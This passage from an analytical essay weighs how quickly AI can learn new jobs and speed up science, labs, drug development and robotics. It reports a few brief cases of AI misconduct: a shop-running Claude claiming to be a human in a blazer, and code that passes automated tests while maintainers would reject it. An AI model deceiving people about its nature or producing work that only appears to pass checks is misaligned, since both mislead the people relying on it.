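The students recovered from setbacks better than the agents did. After a bad attempt, the top three students set a personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Some agents also drew conclusions too quickly. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent saw a combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

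Li and colleagues also tested something close to Davidson's claim by changing the characters and layout between attempts while keeping the underlying rules. Claude Sonnet 5 then improved less than half as fast, while the stronger Opus 5's rate of improvement fell by only about a seventh. If that pattern holds, better models will be better at applying lessons to new situations. But all these games give quick and perfectly consistent feedback, which office work doesn't.

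None of this learning changed the models' weights, so it would be lost if the record of the games were deleted. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy. The researchers let a model learn from a record of its own attempts, then train it to behave the same way without the record. On software tasks and text adventures, the model kept at least 65% of its gains and matched ordinary reinforcement learning with less than a ninth as many attempts. Patel complains that models lose what they learn at the end of a session. That now looks more like an engineering problem, although these were still tasks with clear results.

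### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, a computer checks only part of what matters. Reed's figure, that maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench, matches the result of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) Four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for the study. They weren't told which changes were by AI. Some of the changes they rejected were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the fault.

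Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as 100%, which turns an AI's approval rate of 34% into 50%. After this correction, approval was still on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests.

METR doesn't conclude that AI can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well over a year old, so the figure of one half is probably out of date. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests can also err the other way, rejecting sound repairs because they were written to check a different one, though METR found only one such case among 27 faults.

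Reed uses the gap as an example of Goodhart's law, but the study gives his conclusion only limited support. Newer models also did better with the maintainers, though perhaps improving somewhat more slowly than on the tests, so the progress was real even though the automatic score overstated it.

### Shops and cafés

Running a business provides much less orderly feedback, and several AI agents have now tried it. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes below cost, and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, although nobody had trained them to run a shop.

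That looks like general ability carrying over to new work, but Anthropic changed several things at once. It gave the agent a system for tracking customers, showed it what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before replying to requests. Some staff had also tired of badgering it for discounts. The agent still made serious mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which American law has banned since 1958, and it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

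Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated version of such a business. Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far", partly because real customers create so many kinds of unexpected situations. For example, a simulated customer could ask for onion futures only if a designer had already thought of them.

A Gemini agent called Mona has run a real café in Stockholm since April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. In about a month it spent over $16,000 and took in $5,700. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the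 cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

Another agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco, where it handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). It has dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), it first needed a reminder of the lateness policy it had written. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) was describing a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

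The latest trial used the best public models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Ranking agents by profit over three days evidently favours agents that do very little.

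These trials are weak evidence about what AI can't do. None of the reports includes a similar business run by a human, and many people would also lose money on a new café, let alone on a three-day-old company. Reed might still cite the trials as a sign that brilliance at mathematics doesn't make a good shopkeeper. That is true of today's models, but how far it supports his argument depends on the particular mistakes. Andon Labs blames Mona's strange orders on old purchases dropping out of the model's context, a general memory weakness that developers could fix without any records from cafés. Failing to attract customers is a better example of Reed's point, since the only way to find out what people in one street want to buy is to sell to them.

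### Results that would favour each side

Researchers could test the dispute by giving AI a job that its developers never trained it for and measuring how much practice it needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does something similar with games, comparing the number of actions an AI takes with the number taken by people new to the game. For a job, researchers could compare the hours of practice that an AI and a human trainee need. If an AI trained mainly on code and mathematics became a competent insurance assessor in about as many hours as a person, that would be strong evidence for Davidson's view. It would support Reed's view if AI had become superhuman at AI research but still needed thousands of recorded careers to learn each new job.

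A company could test Reed's doubt about choosing between learners now, before any software explosion. It could rank a dozen learning methods on digital tasks, then rank them again on a few real jobs with slow results. If the two rankings largely agree, a data centre is enough to select good learners; otherwise, selection too will require testing in the outside world.

In Project Vend, the models and their tools changed together. Andon Labs could run a more informative business trial by keeping the tools the same, putting each new model in charge of the same café, and hiring a human manager for a similar one. Davidson should expect profits to improve as models get better in general, while Reed should expect them to improve mainly after models are trained on records from real cafés.

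The result could also fall between the two views. An AI might need no more practice than a person but still have to wait as long as a person does to see how each decision turned out. Davidson would then be right about how little data AI needs, but AI would still take years to become a better judge of long-term investments than the best people.

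## Can reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

If an AI could work out the result of a decision beforehand, it wouldn't have to wait to see it. People can sometimes do this. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites, each fixed above a point on the equator, could relay radio and telephone signals around most of the world, and Epoch AI estimates that he was about 19 years ahead of his time. Clarke needed no new experiments because he was combining laws that had already been tested. It is harder to say how much a far better reasoner could find out about things nobody has tested.

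### The third frame of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) gives the boldest answer. People on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 notice stars changing brightness, one star a second. Each change carries one bit of information. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture, and then nothing more arrives for ten years. From the first two pictures, physicists work out that the objects shown are in a five-dimensional space, and begin to guess how they move. The third picture forces a major revision, but the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

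Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations far from efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but he thinks the limit is extremely high. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits. He measures human learning against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every theory a computer could run, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, and updates those probabilities on the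 evidence. Nobody can use it because it would need infinite computing power, but it shows how much information people leave unused.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replies that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. A 400-megapixel camera tells you no more than a cheap one if the lens cap is on. The first few frames of a falling apple do reveal a lot, perhaps including that space has three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating, but the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing.

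The webcam also doesn't show that masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other, which on its own counts slightly against Newton. By his formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment to measure such a force in the 18th century, with very heavy balls and a case to keep out draughts. Physicists needed even finer measurements to choose general relativity over Newton's theory. One was of Mercury's orbit, which turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

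The frames would fit many other theories too. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, and the software that made them contains neither theory of gravity. A mind that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they show.

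Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be among the superintelligence's hypotheses, whereas titotal asks whether it could know that the theory was true. The spaceship example partly supports Yudkowsky, because Einstein started towards general relativity from the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. A very good reasoner might well reach that idea by watching an apple fall, but it would still need measurements to choose between its hypotheses.

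A good list of theories can still save many experiments. If a thousand theories are equally likely, ten well-chosen yes-or-no experiments can be enough to find the right one, while testing them one at a time may take hundreds. So better reasoning could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed in many fields, though not to zero. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story, who have millions of years to think, read the aliens' physics papers, learn from the aliens' experiments, and get an alien to mix the chemicals for their first machines.

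### Knowing the laws and calculating with them

A real AI would have a big advantage over the one with the webcam, because it could look up the laws of physics. In a follow-up, titotal argues that there is still an enormous gap between knowing the laws and knowing what they imply, because the calculations can be impossibly slow.

Quantum mechanics governs atoms and molecules, and the size of an exact quantum description grows exponentially with the number of particles. Describing n particles that can each be in two states takes 2^n numbers. For thirty particles, that is about a billion numbers, which fit in the memory of a good laptop. For fifty, they take up about 18 million gigabytes. For three hundred, there are more numbers than atoms in the observable universe. A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons, and each can be in far more than two states. No known method for ordinary computers avoids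 this growth for all systems. Large quantum computers could avoid it for some problems, but they would have to be much bigger and more reliable than the first ones.

Physicists and chemists therefore use approximations, which trade accuracy for speed. titotal compares two ways to calculate a material's band gap, which determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. The cruder method's running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the better one's grows with the fourth power. If the cruder method took one minute for 100 electrons and the better one took 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the cruder method would take about two years and the better one about 19,000 years. In a 2006 comparison, the cruder method was often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the better one was still off by about 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals.

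Methods have improved since then, and AI may well find much better ones. But researchers can't tell from an approximation alone how wrong it is for a new material. They find out by comparing it with measurements, or with a more exact calculation if one is feasible. They then use the approximation to search through thousands of candidates and make only the best few.

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether AI models can find new materials that carry heat out of stacked computer chips, and checks their proposals by simulation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run. Yet across all seven models tested, only one proposed material had a plausible recipe. A simulation may correctly predict that a crystal would be stable without showing how to make it. The company is now trying to make the materials in its own laboratory.

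### Why better measurements buy so little time

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. An error of δ at the start becomes δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, the sensors are accurate to 0.05 degrees, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 5 degrees. The forecast would stay useful for about 13 days. Sensors ten times as accurate would add less than a week, and sensors a million times as accurate would add about 40 days. A useful forecast a year ahead would require sensors about 10^53 times as accurate. More intelligence can't make up the difference, because next year's weather depends on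 differences too small for the sensors to measure.

However, chaos doesn't rule out all prediction or control. We can't predict the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but we can be confident that the month will be warmer than January. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. People can also control things that they can't predict far ahead. A pilot can keep a plane on course without foreseeing every gust, because she can correct for each one as it comes. An AI could control a factory or an epidemic in the same way, but only if it could keep observing and intervening.

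The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that even if we knew the starting point perfectly, we couldn't find out what many systems will do without roughly as much computation as the systems themselves perform. He calls these systems "computationally irreducible" and thinks the limit applies to any AI too. But *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* adds that every such system also contains endless "pockets of computational reducibility", simplifying features that let a mind skip some of the computation. Wolfram sees scientific progress as a search for these pockets. His principle is hard to use for forecasting because we can't tell from it whether a given question, such as how a tumour will respond to a drug, lies inside a pocket.

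### What AlphaFold replaced

Many protein shapes turned out to be predictable without an experiment or a full simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape in a laboratory, researchers often have to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, which can take months or years. Simulating every atom as the chain folds is also extremely slow for most proteins. Yudkowsky has said that critics of his scenarios used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding.

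In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold solved much of the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. In a contest that year, the organisers gave competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. For about two thirds of them, AlphaFold's predictions were roughly as accurate as the experiments. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. Biologists now begin many projects by looking up a shape they would once have spent a year trying to measure.

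AlphaFold predicts protein structures using patterns learned from data, rather than by calculating from the laws of physics. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that laboratories around the world had been filling since 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so these paired changes are clues to the protein's shape. AlphaFold tends to do worse on proteins with few known relatives.

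Each experiment in the archive therefore stood in for more than a thousand others. This striking success supports the hope that AI will get much more out of old data, and it should make us wary of confident claims that some problem is too hard to compute. But collecting the data took half a century, and the contest's organisers needed new experiments to show that the predictions were right.

AlphaFold's example is most encouraging for fields that also have an archive of many thousands of results in a standard form, covering most of the variety that matters. The public record of how new molecules affect the human body is much patchier, because companies have kept many of their failures private and most molecules have never been given to anyone. Predicting a protein's shape may also help a chemist find a drug that sticks to it, but it doesn't show whether blocking that protein makes patients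 better.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Even if AI can't avoid experiments, it might do them much faster. The best-known early attempt was the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays, and an AI chooses what to try next. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). *Nature* later published a correction.

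The robots had carried out the experiments, so the failure lay mainly in interpreting the results. The faster an automated lab works, the faster it will record errors if it misinterprets its X-ray patterns. According to Sisson, the A-Lab now completes its loop about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although people still choose the direction of the research and get alerts at night when a rack jams.

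A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks provides better numbers. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues let GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method uses a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and robots made them and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

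The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one cut the cost of a gram of protein from the previous record of $698 to $422 and produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 designed the first round from its existing knowledge, without any laboratory results. The lowest cost fell in every later round, so that knowledge alone hadn't been enough to find the best mixtures. But it did help GPT-5 suggest several of the ingredients that had made the previous record possible, before GPT-5 saw the paper that set that record.

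The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, but it is hard to say what caused it because several things had changed by then. GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis tools and the record-setting paper, and Ginkgo's staff had improved both the DNA and the bacterial extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also notes that the work optimised production of a single protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test.

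Newer systems can handle more varied work. *Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI-native lab AutoDNA appears in Nature* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, describes a laboratory in which AI agents search the literature, plan an experiment, write the code and control more than 20 kinds of instrument. In one run, the lab encoded digital data in 78 strands of DNA, then read them and recovered the data exactly. The run took 11,382 machine operations over 203.5 hours, and people did little except clear away waste and refill supplies. When several experiments shared the instruments, better scheduling cut the total time to about a third.

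AutoDNA first runs its code in a simulation of the laboratory. The simulation once caught an instruction to measure a sample that nobody had loaded yet. Simulation works well here because it only has to track where things are and how much liquid they hold. The biology is much harder to simulate. In a commentary quoted by Sina, James Zou of Stanford says AI may design a promising molecule in minutes, while people need weeks or months to test it.

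Google's automated laboratory shows why experiments are still needed. *AI agent completes closed-loop wet-lab test on its own* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the system was looking for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. It identified one as an improvement, but a control experiment showed that the molecule wasn't binding to myoglobin at all. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round produced better results. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still check its plans.

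Setting up a new kind of experiment used to require specialist engineers, but AI is beginning to do that work too. In *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, an AI system at the University of Toronto developed the robot skills for making quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 small wells, with people approving the plans. The system could reduce the engineering work, but the crystals still spent eight hours at 60°C.

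### Side by side or one after another

In the Ginkgo project, a mixture usually had to sit for 20 hours before the robots measured the protein. Testing all 29,527 mixtures one after another would have taken 67 years of waiting. The laboratory tested thousands at once, so the unavoidable waiting was closer to six periods of 20 hours, or five days. The project still took six months, nearly all of it spent on other things, such as filling plates, buying ingredients, fixing the equipment and waiting for a free machine. Better automation could remove much of that extra time, so a similar project might one day take a few weeks, with no change in the chemistry.

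How much time an AI can save by running tests in parallel depends on which tests it already knows to run. Suppose it wants to find the lowest dose of a chemical that kills a culture of bacteria. The answer lies between 1 and 1,024 milligrams, and each test takes a day. The AI can test the middle dose, discard half of the range and repeat.

| Doses tested each day | Days needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
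| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Going from ten days to two takes about six times as many tests, and going from two days to one multiplies the number by more than 16. A company with plenty of robots might gladly run the extra tests. Better reasoning can also reduce the number of rounds. If theory narrows the range to 32 milligrams beforehand, 31 tests on a single day are enough.

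But this works only because the AI can list every dose in advance. If the first experiment reveals an unexpected protein, nobody could have prepared the follow-up experiment on that protein before seeing the result. Running more tests at once doesn't help then, unless the AI guesses well enough to include that protein among them. Sequences like this are common in basic research, which is one reason to expect AI to speed up optimising known processes more than discovering new ones. Still, if each experiment takes a day, even a sequence of a hundred takes only a few months.

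### Where drug development has become faster

In trials on people, each step takes much longer. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the usual stages, using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Stage | People | Usual length | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
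| Phase 3: does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the last column gives a chance of about 6% that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through all three.

AI has shortened the work that comes before this table. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reported that its programmes from 2021 to 2024 took an average of about 13 months to choose a molecule for formal safety testing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. The company supplied both figures and may have picked easier targets than average, but a saving of a year or two is plausible for a stage that consists largely of designing molecules and testing them in the laboratory.

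Clinical trials have changed much less. According to the tracker, as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Its Phase 3 trials began in late 2023, so getting from the start of Phase 3 to a decision will have taken more than three years. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other AI candidates have failed, including one in Phase 1 and another early in Phase 2.

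Some of the time spent on trials has little to do with biology. Insilico's drug for a lung-scarring disease entered a Phase 2 trial in China in mid-2023, and the company announced the results in the autumn of 2024. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks. Much of the remaining time went on recruiting patients at many hospitals, waiting for the last ones to finish, and analysing the data. As in the Ginkgo project, better organisation could save a lot of time before biology became the limit.

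Better predictions would also help more drugs succeed in trials. If AI chose drugs so well that twice as many passed Phase 2, about 13% of those entering trials would succeed instead of 6%. Patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, but none of those drugs would arrive any sooner.

At present speeds, a drug that an AI starts designing today would probably take five to ten years to reach patients, including the laboratory work, animal safety tests and FDA review. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years. That seems right if trials stay as they are, because ten years leaves time for only one or two generations of drugs, and researchers designing the second could learn little from the final results of the first. Amodei's faster forecast depends on drugs working so well that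 small, short trials can prove it.

The three phases mostly happen in sequence for an ethical reason. Each phase exposes more people to the drug, and the previous phase's results justify the risk. During the COVID pandemic, vaccine developers overlapped the phases, which saved months but meant risking a great deal of money on vaccines that might have failed.

Slow diseases are the hardest case. Researchers may have to wait 25 years to test directly whether a drug given to healthy 50-year-olds prevents dementia at 75. They could measure something in the blood that changes sooner, but they would need good evidence that changing it prevents dementia, and the first such evidence usually comes from long trials. An AI might find a more reliable early sign in the records of people whom doctors have followed for decades, but it would still depend on those decades of observation, much as AlphaFold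 depended on 50 years of work on protein crystals.

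## How fast robots and factories could open the physical world to AI

How long a drug trial takes depends in large part on biology. Most physical work, such as wiring a building or assembling a pump, has no comparable built-in delay and depends mainly on having enough capable workers or robots. If AI became superhuman at every kind of desk work tomorrow, it would still have to build robots or direct people to get any of this work done.

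### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do well on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The pattern has lasted. Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and five days later Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported that leading language models, each controlling a simulated robot, had put five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts.

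Moravec's own explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract reasoning only very recently, so the older skills rely on far more unconscious processing. This may be part of the answer, but AI hasn't gained abilities in the order it suggests. Vision is ancient, yet programs matched people on a standard image-labelling test around 2015, years before any program could write a decent essay.

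A lack of data would better explain that order. People had put millions of labelled photographs and trillions of words online, but almost nobody had recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a shoelace. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that mistakes during practice do much less harm with text. A wrong answer to a maths problem wastes a little computing, while a self-driving car's mistake can kill someone.

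The same essay puts more weight on a third explanation, hardware. It argues that even a perfect controller couldn't do every human job with the hands robots have now.

Having a person operate a robot remotely can show whether its hardware or its control is the problem. If she can fold sheets with it, the hardware is good enough for folding sheets. A reader of the essay makes roughly this point, noting that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours and asking why an AI that had been through an intelligence explosion would be any worse at it. The reader also recalls an old video of a remotely operated robot cleaning a messy house. One video is weak evidence, but for chores like these, much of the delay could disappear as soon as AI got better at control. Jobs that need a stronger or more sensitive hand would still require better hardware.

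### What robots could do in late 2026

On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced its newest vision-language-action model, which turns an instruction and camera images into movements of a robot's arms and hands (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids from the American company Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success (Gasgoo, 2026, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*). Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had helped a great deal and that performance dropped only slightly on the real lines (quoted in Song, 2026, *Google Launches Its Strongest Robot Model*).

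That is quick learning, if his account is right, but the task was narrow. Ifeng Tech's *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the lines ran. So we can't tell whether the robots could keep up with human workers or run for a month without repairs. If the 96% figure applies to each bracket and a container needs 20 of them, the robot would fill only about 44% of containers without a mistake.

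Success also varied a lot between tasks. Zhidongxi's *Google Brings Out Its Strongest Robot VLA* (2026) reports that in the laboratory the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, where its predecessor always failed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

Artificial Analysis tested general language models instead. Each one controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But no run by any model ended with any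 laundry in the washing machine.

Learning a task from five attempts and some notes is closer to how a person learns than to how language models learnt to write. This lends some support to Tom Davidson's view that AI could pick up new jobs quickly. But simulated motors don't wear out, and simulated cloth only roughly resembles real cloth, so neither the piano nor the laundry result reliably shows how a real G1 would perform.

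On real robots, success rates are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. According to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra Hits Embodied Models Hard Again* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

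The older model was particularly weak at precise contact. Synced's *Is the OpenAI of Robotics OpenAI Itself?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, says it also had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and that it is far too large to run on board a robot.

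Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, thinks the results could be very different in a year. The odds that the best system outscores π0, a leading robot model from 2024, doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. At the new pace, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year, for about $12 each, compared with about a quarter of them at the old pace.

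Three months is a short time from which to predict a year, especially since most of the gain came from two models released eight days apart. Across 21 language models, those that are better at programming are usually also better at controlling robots, which suggests that some ability carries over from desk work. But the two newest leaders are much better at controlling robots than you would expect from their coding scores, and Playground believes that AI companies have started training them specifically for robots. If so, the latest jump is better evidence for Tom Reed's claim that AI gets good at what it practises than for ability carrying over from desk work.

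### Hands, touch and training data

Inference Magazine quotes comparisons of strength and touch in human and robot hands. An average man can lift at least 40 kilograms off the ground with both hands, while the Shadow hand, advertised as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, could carry 4 kilograms. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, whereas one robot hand had 17 sensors and another had 94. These robot figures are getting old. Apollo 2's newer hand has five fingers that can move in 22 independent ways, although extra joints don't provide a sense of touch.

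Some results for Google's previous model, from July 2026, look like what you'd expect from a robot that can't feel much. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. To screw a bulb in, you have to line up the thread, which people do largely by feel. Better control might solve this without better sensors, since a person wearing thick gloves can usually get a bulb in eventually.

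ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on skins that sense pressure and on artificial muscles. Electric motors are weak for their weight and work badly when very small, which is a problem for fingers. AI could suggest new materials and layouts for the sensors, but somebody still has to build a prototype and test whether it survives a month of hard use. Laboratories can test many designs at once, as they do with chemical mixtures, so hardware research needn't take decades, though it would be surprising if it took only weeks.

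Training data is probably easier to get than better robot hands. In 2023 Google trained RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, on 130,000 demonstrations by robots. If each lasted half a minute, that is about 1,100 hours, or seven months of one person's full-time work. Companies now collect such data deliberately, and Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot "Robot Park" in Texas for this purpose (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). Each new robot may also need less data. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that one of its models could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

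There are still very few humanoid robots for AI to control. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that companies had ever made fewer than 100,000, even counting small social robots that can talk to customers but can't assemble anything. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials go well. Humanoids aren't the only useful robots, but at that rate they would make little difference to the economy, however capable their software became.

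### Robots that build robots

Production could grow much faster if robots made more robots. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion and expects it to begin after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. The chip-production loop is one part of the industrial explosion, which Forethought divides into three stages.

In the first stage, AI plans whole factories and directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can observe and advise them as they work. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold. The best manual workers produce perhaps twice as much as the average worker, the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double the workforce, which multiplies to a twelvefold increase. This would be a one-off gain, so the stage has no doubling time.

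A tenfold gain seems too high without new equipment. Bricklayers who worked twice as fast would soon run out of bricks. The best firms also do well partly because they have better machines, and advice can't provide those.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and networks of automated factories make the parts for more robots and factories. Forethought's main estimate is that the number of robots would first double in about a year, although its appendix also suggests "a few years". The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. One of Forethought's two calculations starts from American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output consisted of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because automated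 factories could run day and night under better management.

Under the other calculation's assumptions, a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The estimate rises to one or two years if new factories have to be built, then roughly halves if AI does the office work for free.

Both methods are rough, as Forethought admits. The first leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturing depends on, which would also have to grow. A year therefore looks optimistic for the first doubling, but not absurd. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years when demand was high.

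Growth would then speed up, because robots would get cheaper as people and machines got better at making them. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from the bottom up. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and it takes days or weeks as the shortest doubling time robots could reach. But flies and rats grow by eating complicated molecules that other organisms have made, whereas robots would have to start from ore. The comparison shows that physics allows machines with simple brains to copy themselves in days, but it is very little help in estimating how long it would take to invent machines that can also build a steelworks.

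### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose there are 100,000 robots, each as capable as a human worker, and their number doubles every year. To match 100 million workers, they must multiply a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or ten years. After five years, there would be only 3.2 million robots, about 3% of the target.

The table compares this with the recent six-year doubling time and with a faster case, in which the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

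| Workforce to match | Doubling every six years | Doubling every year | Doubling every year at first, then faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 years | 6.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 100 million | 60 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |
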